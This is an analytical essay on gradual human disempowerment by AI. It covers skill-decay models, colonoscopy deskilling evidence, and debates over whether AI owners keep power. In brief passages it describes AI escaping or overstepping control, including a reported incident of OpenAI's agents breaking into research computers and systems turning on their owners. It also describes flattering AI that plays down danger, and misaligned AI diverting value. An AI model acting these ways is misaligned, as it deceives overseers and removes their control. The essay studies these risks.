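If people always delegated the same share *p* of their tasks, their skill would settle at a single level, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). With Δ = 2, somebody who delegated 30% of tasks would end up at about 0.54. But when delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes: the person has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything.

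A saddle, a balance point that a small push can upset, lies between these outcomes. People who start with less delegation than a boundary running through the saddle end with full skill, and those who start with more end in dependence. The boundary is lower for people with less skill, so a beginner can become dependent after delegating an amount that would do an expert no lasting harm.

### A learner who does better with AI and still loses

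In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, the AI system has skill 0.5, and a learner starts with skill 0.4, delegating 30% of tasks. The decay strength Δ is 2 and the adjustment speed κ is 3. The saddle point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3. A learner there is as good as the AI system and so has no reason to delegate more or less, and learning (2/3 × 1/2) balances forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 1/2).

AI helps at the start. Working alone, the learner would have an expected loss of 0.36, and delegating 30% of tasks lowers this to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327. But a learner with skill 0.4 who starts by delegating more than about 24% of tasks ends up fully dependent on AI, so this learner will too. An equally skilled learner who started by delegating 20% would have a slightly higher loss at first (0.338) but end with full skill.

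Solving the two equations step by step gives the path below. The model's time units have no fixed length, so they could be months or years.

| Time | Skill | Tasks delegated | Loss with AI | Loss if working alone from now on | Loss if the learner had never used AI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
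| 10 | 0.11 | over 99% | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

(The fifth column gives the loss at the moment the learner gives up AI, before any new practice helps.)

On any given day, the learner does better with AI than they would without it, and they never do worse than at the start. Their skill rises a little before it falls. The learner's own results therefore give no reason to stop. The loss appears only in the last column, which shows how the learner would have done if they had never used AI. They would have been behind for about a quarter of a time unit and ahead from then on.

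This makes it less likely that AI developers will notice their own decline in time. Suppose a founder lets an AI system plan her company's strategy. She can compare its plans only with those she could write today, and as hers get worse, she may conclude that the AI system is improving. A rival founder who had kept practising could show her what she had lost, but competition may have driven out any such rival, in which case she would not feel the loss.

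Better AI lowers the boundary, so more people start on the side that leads to dependence. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any starting skill short of perfect, and any delegation above zero, a sufficiently good AI system leads to dependence. If AI keeps improving, an official who used it safely in 2026 could end up on that side of the boundary by 2030 without changing any habits.

The harm from relying on AI also stays hidden for longer when the AI is better. Someone who starts at skill 0.4 and practises without AI needs about 0.7 time units to match an AI system with skill 0.5, about 11 to match one with skill 0.9, and about 103 to match one with skill 0.99. Until fairly close to when they catch up, they may look foolish for giving up AI.

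The model overestimates people by assuming that anyone who practises for long enough becomes perfect, and so eventually beats any imperfect AI system. If AI became better at a job than any person could be, even long practice would lead to worse results than using the AI. People who relied on AI would then lose only their independence, which expected loss doesn't measure.

In other respects the model may be too pessimistic. It assumes that people learn nothing from the work they delegate, although a junior lawyer can learn a lot by reading a good contract. When Huang and Vishnoi added this kind of learning, dependent people kept some skill, but the dependent outcome remained. They also made the quality of the AI system's work depend on the user's skill, as when an expert gives it better instructions. This weakened the pull towards delegation, but the model still had two outcomes. They present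 the model as a guide to what can happen, and have not fitted it to any real group of people.

### Could the learner go back?

Dependence is stable in this model only while people are free to choose AI. If the learner lost access to the AI system at time 10, they would regain their starting skill of 0.4 in about 2.2 time units. Even after 100 units of dependence, recovery would take only about 5.5. Relearning from almost nothing is slow at first but speeds up as skill returns.

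Going back would be painful, though. On the day the AI system disappeared, the learner's expected loss would jump from 0.25 to 0.79, and it would take about three time units of practice to get back to 0.25. A student might put up with that, but a hospital would have to accept three months or three years of bad surgery, depending on whether a time unit is a month or a year.

Whether this learner has passed a point of no return therefore depends on what the people in charge are willing to give up. The learner will never choose to go back, because AI looks better every day. A school or government could still make that choice for the learner, provided enough of its own people see the last column of the table.

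### A threshold for a whole population

*The enrichment paradox* applies a similar model to a population and adds social pressure, so that people delegate partly because others do. With the paper's baseline values and the same letters as before, the equations are

d*s*/d*t* = 0.05(*s* + 0.01)(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) − 0.03*sp*

d*p*/d*t* = 0.5*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *s* + *p*)

Relearning requires practice and some existing skill. The 0.01 represents schools and other help that lets people start from nothing. Delegation grows whenever *a* + *p* is greater than *s*, so people may delegate more even to an AI system that is less skilled than they are. For example, if their skill is 0.8 and the AI system's is 0.75, delegation keeps rising once it exceeds 5%.

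The model has the same two stable outcomes as Huang and Vishnoi's. The paper tests which one a population reaches by simulating 100 people who start with an average skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. After 200 steps, their average skill is still above 0.8 if the AI system's skill is below 0.8. It falls to 0.59 if the AI system's skill is 0.85, to 0.16 if it is 0.90, and to 0.045 if it is 0.95. The paper calls 0.85 a critical threshold because average skill falls most steeply around that value.

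In the equations, full skill remains a stable outcome until the AI system's skill reaches 1. In the simulation, the collapse comes earlier, at 0.85, because random variation pushes people across the boundary and because they start fairly close to it. A population that started with more skill and less delegation would probably withstand better AI. Under the paper's alternative assumptions, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92.

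Unaided practice reduces skill loss in the simulation. With an AI system of skill 0.9, people who must do 20% of their tasks alone end with a skill of 0.305, compared with 0.159 without this rule. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but these people have still lost more than 60% of the skill they started with. They would have to do 40% of their tasks alone to keep average skill above 0.5. Occasional breakdowns of the AI system have a similar effect, because people have to work alone during them.

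The claim that dependence is nearly irreversible is weaker than the paper suggests. Under complete delegation, skill takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. If people then stop delegating, skill returns to 0.8 in about 82 units under the same equation. In one place the paper says getting from nothing to half of full skill takes about 2,000 units, but its equation gives about 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is on the first day.

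The paper also says that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover, but the baseline equation gives a much shorter time. If a time unit is a year, recovery takes about 20 years. If it is a month, people lose much more skill during the decade but regain it in about eight years. Either delay would be serious and would make the last safe starting date much earlier. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, people stay dependent because they keep choosing AI.

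### School scores and exam benchmarks

The paper mainly tests its model on mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The skill equation, with three fitted parameters, accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. This fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the paper measures delegation by the share of each country's people who use the internet. Most of those people were not giving mathematics problems to a machine, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

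Many other things changed as internet use grew. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period. Of those, 17 were lost after 2018, during years that included the Covid school closures. The paper acknowledges Covid and other possible causes, but notes that scores fell more in countries with more internet use. Phones distracting pupils in class could explain that pattern at least as well as pupils delegating their mathematics.

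The fit also can't test the threshold. The threshold depends on people delegating more as their skill declines, but the paper treats internet use as an input that skill doesn't affect. The paper acknowledges that existing evidence supports its rates of skill loss but not the existence of a threshold.

To compare current AI with the threshold, the paper divides AI systems' scores by experts' scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averages 0.86, just above the threshold. But researchers dispute its score on the bar exam, and a lower estimate brings the average down to 0.83, just below the threshold. A later model, GPT-4.1, averages 0.96.

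These ratios are a poor substitute for *a*, which should measure how well AI does the work that people might hand over to it. GPT-4 matched experts on medical exam questions in 2023, yet hospitals did not let it treat their patients. The ratio also cannot exceed 1, so an AI system that equals experts gets the same value as one that far surpasses them. By late 2026 AI could do much more real work than in 2023, which makes the concern about dependence more pressing. But we cannot tell from exam scores which side of a boundary any profession is on.

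### What happened to doctors and students

Better evidence about skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, they turned the tool on or off depending on the date of the examination.

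*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after an AI tool was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

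Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in health care, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they come to depend on AI. The Polish result fits that explanation, but oddly, the same doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations when they used the AI tool, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either their skill had fallen so far that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed.

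Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors and different patients could explain part of the decline. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

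*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether doctors perform worse after they stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

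Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill might disappear once AI is removed. But their trial didn't measure how well doctors worked without AI during the months they were using it, so it can't distinguish doctors who lost skill and regained it from doctors who never lost any. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial also counted only larger polyps, so it would have missed a decline in finding small ones.

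The clinics in the Polish study kept using AI throughout the second period, but *The enrichment paradox* treats the decline as what happens when clinics remove AI after 12 weeks of use. This matters because a doctor who expects AI to help tomorrow may pay less attention today without having lost any ability. Attention could return within days of removing AI, whereas lost ability would take practice to restore.

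In a controlled experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students practised mathematics over four 90-minute sessions. According to *The enrichment paradox*, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline.

This experiment supports the learning half of both models, in which people who delegate their practice learn less. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because the students with GPT-4 did worse than other students but not necessarily worse than they had before the experiment. They may have failed to learn something new. *The enrichment paradox* nevertheless converts the 17% gap into a rate of forgetting per session.

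For gradual disempowerment, a failure to learn could be worse than forgetting. An experienced doctor who has grown careless may recover quickly, and can teach others in the meantime. If a whole generation of doctors never learned to read a scan, nobody could teach the next one after the older doctors died.

### From one person's skill to a country's ability to govern

A country can rely on a small number of experts for many skills. It can run nuclear power stations safely, for example, as long as a few thousand people know how. Average skill could therefore fall a long way without threatening human control, provided that enough experts remained and could train successors.

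The simulations in *The enrichment paradox* partly reflect this. They show 46% to 152% more skill loss when they treat everyone as identical than when they simulate people individually, because some individuals delegate little and stay capable. A government might need only those people, but they would have to be in the right professions, and somebody would have to put them in charge.

People might also use the time that AI frees up to become good at something else. The paper tests this with two skills. When AI can do only one of them, people who put their spare time into the other end up slightly more capable overall. When AI can do both, both skills collapse. For example, a tax official whose calculations are automated can become a better negotiator, but that helps less once AI negotiates better too.

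A model of one person's skill also leaves out changes in the institution. A government can lose capacity while every official keeps the same skills, for example by abolishing the department where they worked together or by letting ministers ignore them. Good records, training colleges and regular emergency rehearsals could also let a government recover faster than its officials' individual skills would suggest.

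Feedback is also worse in government. The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model gets a reliable mark for every task, but a minister who follows AI advice on pensions may not know for 30 years whether it was good. The minister therefore has to judge the advice by how good it seems, and in the model, people who overestimate AI are more likely to end up dependent on it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models institutions directly. Each year, an institution loses a share of its decision-making capacity equal to 8% times the fraction of decisions it delegates, plus another 9% if it leaves that capacity unused. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17% a year and have about 6% of its capacity left after 15 years. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years.

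Those dates depend almost entirely on the assumed rates. Slower losses give 40 to 50 years, and faster ones give 8 to 12. The paper takes its rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and individual memory, and some of the conversions are wrong. It converts monthly skill losses of 5% to 20% into annual losses of about 8% to 12%, but two paragraphs later it converts monthly losses of 10% to 20% into annual losses of 60% to 95%.

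The paper's historical check has a similar problem. It lists US federal spending on prevention in 2007 as both $150 billion and about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so $150 billion would be about 6%.

More fundamentally, the published equation can only reduce an institution's capacity or leave it unchanged. The paper reports some recovery under its most ambitious reforms, but no term in the equation could produce it. Under the equation, if a ministry gave up AI and trained a thousand new analysts, its capacity would stay the same.

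## Whether the people who own AI would lose power at all

People can own things they don't know how to run. A family that has forgotten how to farm can still collect rent on its land, and the owners of AI companies might lose all their professional skills and still collect the profits. If ownership protects them indefinitely, the strong version of the timing argument is right, and gradual disempowerment never seriously harms them.

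### Why the profits could stay in human hands

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers a world in which AI does all the work and nobody earns a salary. He argues that if AI systems can't own anything, all income comes from capital, such as data centres, robots and company shares, which people own. If the law lets AI systems earn wages, those wages may fall to roughly the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can quickly make more copies, and the systems would have almost nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the surplus at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

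In each case people keep the money, though perhaps very few people do. Trammell and Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Machines in the past needed workers to operate them, so when rich people accumulated more machines, returns on machines fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were. Without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

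Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They suggest something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. In practice the rich tend to do better on both, partly because they can invest in young companies before the public can. (Ordinary savers could buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market only from November 2026, when the company was already worth more than $1 trillion.)

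This assumes that AI systems, or whoever controls them, keep respecting the property claims of owners who contribute nothing. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that they would, because seizing human property might disrupt the capital markets that AI systems themselves relied on. This reason would hold even if the AI systems had no use for human workers.

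In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel compares the people who own AI to pensioners. Americans with six-figure salaries pay roughly a fifth of their income to support old people they have never met, because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. But those workers expect to grow old themselves, and AIs would not. A reply beneath the essay argues that few groups, if any, have kept their political power after losing all their economic power. Owners would at least start with economic power, so this argument applies less to them than to people who live on state payments.

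### Could the people at the top save themselves?

Davidson doubts that leaders could lose power against their will, partly because there would be so few of them. He expects a few countries and companies to dominate AI, with dozens of people in charge. If those people have solved alignment, their truthful AI advisers can tell them whether their current course will ruin them.

They would then have to agree to change course. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy because only a few people would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheated could be punished later. At worst, he suggests, leaders could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever the systems had won.

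He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He makes clear that the number comes from a couple of days' thought, but his reasoning is hard to dismiss. Anyone who predicts that the heads of the American and Chinese governments will both lose power needs to explain what would stop them from noticing, or from acting once they had noticed.

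### The aristocrats who owned everything

The usual historical reply is that owners have lost power before. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but were minor players or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years. Duvenaud used the same example in his interview with Rob Wiblin. English landowners could see what was happening and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed out on most of the new wealth.

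Millidge thinks they failed partly because capital changed form, from fields to factories and railways. They couldn't buy a share of everything, since much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't invest in. Small losses also compound. If existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth, their share halves after about 69 rounds. If they capture half, it falls below 1% after seven rounds.

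Owners who looked only at their wealth might not notice any loss over those seven rounds. If the economy grew tenfold in each round while their share of it halved, their wealth would grow fivefold each time. After seven rounds they would have less than 1% of the economy but be about 78,000 times richer than when they started. Millidge expects people to live much better during this period.

The analogy has a serious weakness because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of turnover to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns and can leave to their children. Davidson likewise sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property. He argues that he could let his AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still own the money. Even Millidge thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build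 AI agents that answer to nobody, though he fears they could arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy.

AI developers also resemble the industrialists more than the landowners, because they own the new kind of capital. If history is a guide, they will probably do well until something newer replaces that capital.

### Owning a company without controlling it

Owners can keep their income and still lose control. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish between receiving money from capital and deciding what the capital does. Their paper is about how governments might share wealth with citizens, but a founder could also end up with the money and no control. Millidge points out that managers already have much more practical control than most shareholders, because they know the business and work on it every day. AI managers would be faster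 and harder to follow. He concludes that people could pass the practical point of no return long before they lost their majority of the wealth.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit rejects the idea of dozens of people controlling states and large companies. He argues that the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. A chief executive who stops pursuing growth, for example, may soon lose the job. Kulveit expects institutions' AI systems to serve the institutions rather than their leaders. A government's AI could serve the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight it. If the AI serves the state as a whole, politicians may end up approving whatever it proposes.

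Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. One answer is that other people may have good reasons to stop them. A comment on *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an aligned AI might follow its company's written specification, which need not tell it to obey the chief executive's every order. That would be a sensible safeguard against an executive seizing power, but it would also mean that an executive who had a sincere change of heart in 2040 couldn't simply order the company's AI to give power back to the public.

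Legal ownership protects people only if something enforces it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but objects that it also depends on unstated premises that people will remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions while surrounded by far more capable minds, and have their property respected without limit. If AI systems can own capital, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. He also quotes Kulveit, who calls faith in AI company shares the second level of "cope", after the belief that one's labour will always be valuable.

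Mowshowitz is right that owning shares would not restrain a hostile superintelligence, but this applies mainly to misaligned AI, which Davidson excludes from his argument. With aligned AI, the threat to property would come from people, such as voters who want the wealth or rivals with better-armed robots.

### Faithful advisers and ruthless competitors

Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everybody a faithful personal AI would not solve the problem. Companies and governments would have AI too, and could pay for much more computing power. Today somebody who sues a large corporation can sometimes outwit it, because the corporation also relies on human brains. A cheap personal AI might have no chance of outwitting the best system a corporation could buy. The corporation's many AI systems would also share one goal, whereas personal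 AIs would represent people who disagree.

Kulveit says it is unclear how much such differences in ability would matter. His research group tried to find out by having AI systems bargain with one another, but cut nearly all of this work for lack of money. His argument is strong for ordinary citizens but weaker for founders, who could afford excellent AI of their own. One reader asked him why companies would end up acting in ways catastrophic for their shareholders, which is the main thing anyone who expects owners to lose power has to explain.

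Defenders of the theory usually argue that competition would cause owners to lose power. In another online debate, one defender imagined two teams, each made up of people and AI. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would win, and that its people would no longer be in power.

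A critic replied that the careful team's AI could pursue power in the same way and leave people to decide later what to do with it. If alignment were solved, the condition would put the careful team at almost no disadvantage, and it would win nearly half the time. If alignment weren't solved, the team might need to spend a month on safety work with a 50% chance of success. Suppose the team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. To win, it would have to start more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3, and succeed at the safety work, so its chance of winning would fall to 1/6.

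That is a large loss, but the team takes it only once. The loss is much worse if keeping people in charge slows growth permanently. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes. One insists on approving major decisions, and her fortune grows 20% a year. The other approves nothing, and his grows 25%. After 50 years, the first owner has only about 11.5% of their combined wealth. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether owners can hand over every decision and still trust their AI to follow them when they eventually give an order. If they can, Davidson is right that they needn't choose between wealth and control.

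Owners might also choose to give up control. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who accepts a century of wealth and power, after which an AI takes full control of the leader's domain. The more people accept such bargains, the harder it is for others to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. The bargain would suit a 60-year-old founder who expected to live to 90, though perhaps not one who expected AI to cure ageing.

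Owners' values could change as well. Kulveit says anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's thinking, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. If AI systems wrote most of what owners read, they might persuade owners to give up control. Davidson answers that people would own those AI systems too, and that Musk remains exceptionally productive. Davidson also expects ideas that visibly ruin people to lose their appeal. That argument works for an idea that makes owners neglect their businesses, but much less well for one that makes them hand their businesses over to excellent AI managers, because those owners would look more successful than ever.

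### Davidson's best case against himself

Davidson also tried to build the most plausible story in which everybody loses power, including the elite. In it, AI systems are somewhat misaligned and spend part of their effort on things nobody values, though they don't seek power. Companies that tolerate this grow faster than those that don't, and people adopt beliefs that excuse it. Some decide that an AI's preferences are as worthy as their own, and others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away. People also prefer AI that plays down the danger, so AI companies gradually stop offering systems that tell the truth about it.

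By the end, anybody who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them only a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value to its own purposes. Some people see what is happening and invest carefully to keep their influence, but they are a shrinking minority.

In this story the elite consists of hundreds of company leaders, officials and owners, rather than a few dozen, who distrust one another and can't verify one another's promises. Davidson adds that they "are not going to die", so their selfish reasons to stop are weak. An owner who still has a beautiful house and a long life ahead of her may not care much that distant galaxies will go to waste.

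Davidson then asks whether this could happen even if alignment were solved. Companies might sell flattering AI because customers like it, and come to believe their own claims that it is honest. The owners would then have no truthful adviser either. Davidson finds this coherent but doubts it would go that far. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would want honest systems for their own work, and a company could keep one for internal use.

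He also notes that cultures often change because old people die, which might stop happening. One reply was that old people mostly lose their influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch. Billionaires are a partial exception, since many keep their voting shares into old age.

### Three futures for the owners

**Owners never lose.** This is the strong version of the timing argument. Developers may never reach a point of no return, because they could still order their AI systems to share power in 2060. Premise 1 would then be false for them, but the conclusion would still hold, because they would have no selfish motive to give the order. The public would have to hope for their generosity. Developers might share their money, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do by giving most of their equity to charity, but donations would not give the public control.

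**Owners lose last.** In this weak version, the timing argument works as stated. A founder might be wealthy and nominally in charge until 2050, then find that nobody carries out her orders and that the people who could have run the country without AI retired in the 2030s.

If owners lose power early, premise 2 fails, and the argument that developers share everyone's fate is at its strongest. The loss would have to be larger than the harms developers already bear. It could come from a government taking their companies or from AI systems acting against them.

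### If a government takes the companies

By mid-2026, American politicians were discussing whether the state should own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on certain companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have voting rights and board seats, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that President Trump called the idea of public stakes "very interesting" and that officials held preliminary talks with Altman and others at AI companies about voluntarily giving shares to the government. The government had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.

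The milder proposals would hardly affect the people who own AI. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) says OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. A 5% levy on Amodei's $23 billion stake would cost him about $1.2 billion, which probably wouldn't change how he lives or works. Sanders's tax would cost him about $11.5 billion. Even then, the founders might keep their majority of shareholder votes unless the law also overrode the special share that carries 50.1% of them. If that share kept its votes and all the other shares voted equally, the public fund would have about 25% of the votes.

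Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but expects governments to gain influence through shareholdings, contracts and national security vetoes. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said in March 2026 that nationalisation didn't seem very likely on the current path, though he had long thought it might be better if governments built AGI. Governments can also take control without owning shares. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, according to a Fortune report relayed by SoylentNews. The act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for critical goods.

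A developer who feared losing half her company to a tax would have a strong selfish reason to act, but her obvious response would be to fight the tax. Slowing the spread of AI would help her only if it calmed the voters who wanted the tax. After a full seizure, officials would control the AI systems instead of her, and the question about self-interest would apply to them. They might have even less reason to share power, since the profits would pay for the government and the same systems could run the police.

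### If the systems turn on their owners

Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is that people get partway into gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or lose control in a much faster takeover. People who had handed most decisions to AI would find it hard to resist. The owners would lose power sooner than in a gradual process, which might have taken a century, but not necessarily before the point of no return.

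Only some failures would give developers a reason to act and leave them able to do so. An AI system that was caught defrauding its own company of $10 billion might persuade a founder to take decisions back from it. One that took over the company, the banks and the army in a week would leave her unable to. The first kind of failure has become easier to imagine since OpenAI's agents broke into the company's research computers, although one incident can't establish that small failures will come before large ones.

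### Which future looks most likely

If AI remains reliably aligned, the leading owners and officials seem more likely to keep their power than to lose it late in the process. Davidson describes familiar ways for rich people to stay rich, as do Trammell and Patel, whereas Kulveit and Duvenaud have not fully explained how people with enormous wealth, good advice and obedient machines would lose control of them. Kulveit and Duvenaud's best arguments concern control rather than income, and depend on owners not noticing or not minding that they are losing it. Those arguments are strong enough that a late loss of power remains a serious possibility.

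If alignment is poor, the estimate changes a great deal, because Davidson's argument depends mostly on AI being obedient. A sudden loss becomes much more likely, and so does the slow drift in his opposing story. In 2026, governments began to make claims on AI companies and AI agents escaped their developers' control, which is some evidence that an early loss could happen. But the governments' claims were small, and the one that came closest to a serious loss was only a senator's proposal.

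The conclusion that self-interest won't prompt developers to act in time therefore holds whether they keep their power or lose it late. It would be wrong only if they lost some power early, blamed the loss on the spread of AI, and were still in charge of their companies. A law that let AI systems own property would make owners more likely to lose power eventually, but it probably wouldn't make them lose it any sooner, because the systems would need time to accumulate wealth and the owners would be getting richer in the meantime.

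## Whether developers act on losses they foresee

One objection to premise 3, that self-interest won't move developers until they feel a loss, is that owners may foresee losses while they are still growing richer. People save for old age decades before they stop working, and they insure houses that will probably never burn down. If developers are equally sensible, a loss they expect in 2045 could change what they do in 2027, and it would hardly matter that the loss came after the point of no return.

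Financial markets strengthen the objection. Investors value a share by what they expect it to earn. If they expected the owners of AI companies to lose everything in 2045, they would pay less for the shares now, and founders would bear part of the loss many years early. But share prices fall only for losses that investors expect shareholders to bear. If gradual disempowerment takes influence from everyone else and sends the profits to owners, share prices rise.

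### What a distant loss is worth today

Suppose a developer could lose something worth 100 units in 15 years, and it discounts future losses at 5% a year. Avoiding that loss is worth 100/1.05¹⁵, or about 48 units, to it today. If the developer must give up 5 units to slow down, doing so alone is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than 5/48, or about 10 percentage points. A developer with several capable rivals can rarely expect to cut the chance that much by itself. If all the developers slowed down together and cut the chance by 20 points, each would give up 5 units for an expected gain of 9.6.

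The result depends heavily on how far away the loss is.

| Years until the loss | Value of the loss today | Cut in its chance that makes slowing alone worthwhile |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 78 | 6 points |
| 15 | 48 | 10 points |
| 30 | 23 | 22 points |
| 50 | 9 | 57 points |

If the loss is more than about 61 years away, slowing down isn't worth 5 units even if it removes the danger completely. The joint slowdown stops paying after about 28 years. (More patient developers would do more. At a discount rate of 1%, the loss in 15 years is worth 86 units today, and slowing alone pays if it cuts the chance by about 6 points.)

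The cut also can't be larger than the chance the developer started with. A founder who has read Davidson might see an 8% chance that gradual disempowerment ever ruins owners like her. Ending the danger altogether would then be worth 3.8 units to her, so she would be right by her own estimate to refuse to give up 5, even though she foresees the loss.

Even when a joint slowdown would benefit every company, some may not stick to it. Suppose there are five companies, and each one that slows down lowers the chance of the loss by 4 percentage points. If all five slow down, each gains a net 4.6 units. A company that races while the other four slow down still benefits from a 16-point reduction, worth 7.7 units, without giving up anything. Every company would therefore prefer to be the one that cheats, so the agreement needs someone to enforce it.

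Cheating is less tempting if a single racing company can cause the disaster, because the cheat would save 5 units but lose the whole cut, worth 9.6. An AI system that escapes control and attacks everyone is roughly this kind of danger. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the other kind, because each company's sales add a little to society's reliance on AI and no company can prevent disempowerment by holding back alone.

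### Does a racing company count only the risk it adds?

In May 2025, Barnett and his critics disagreed partly about whether companies have this problem. He argued that most senior executives are conventional businesspeople who want market share and profits. Few, he said, want the kind of dominance for which someone might accept a much higher risk of death, so the risk they share with everyone else should restrain them.

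A critic replied that a company in a race weighs only the risk it adds to what its competitors create anyway. For example, if its rivals' work carries a 20% chance of disaster and joining them raises this to 22%, the company weighs only the extra 2 points against its profits, although its staff face the full 22%. Being slightly ahead may also decide whether a company makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. The critic thought most leaders who really expected to build superhuman AI would want a year or two for safety work if their rivals would also wait.

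Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI development, but doubted that it makes the actual pace much faster than is best for society, partly because export controls, tariffs and regulation slow it down. Politicians get the credit for such measures, while the whole world shares the losses from slower progress.

He then proposed a test. If AI companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt forced to race, he would expect them to lobby for measures that would slow everyone, while going as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying, which he took as a sign that the companies didn't want to go much slower. The test was fair, but it gave a different result sixteen months later.

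### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

Anthropic once promised to pause development if necessary, whether or not its rivals did. Its 2023 safety policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else that a model had reached a dangerous level, that governments had turned towards competitiveness, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. One of these was protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which RAND had called "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it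 thinks the whole industry should do. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

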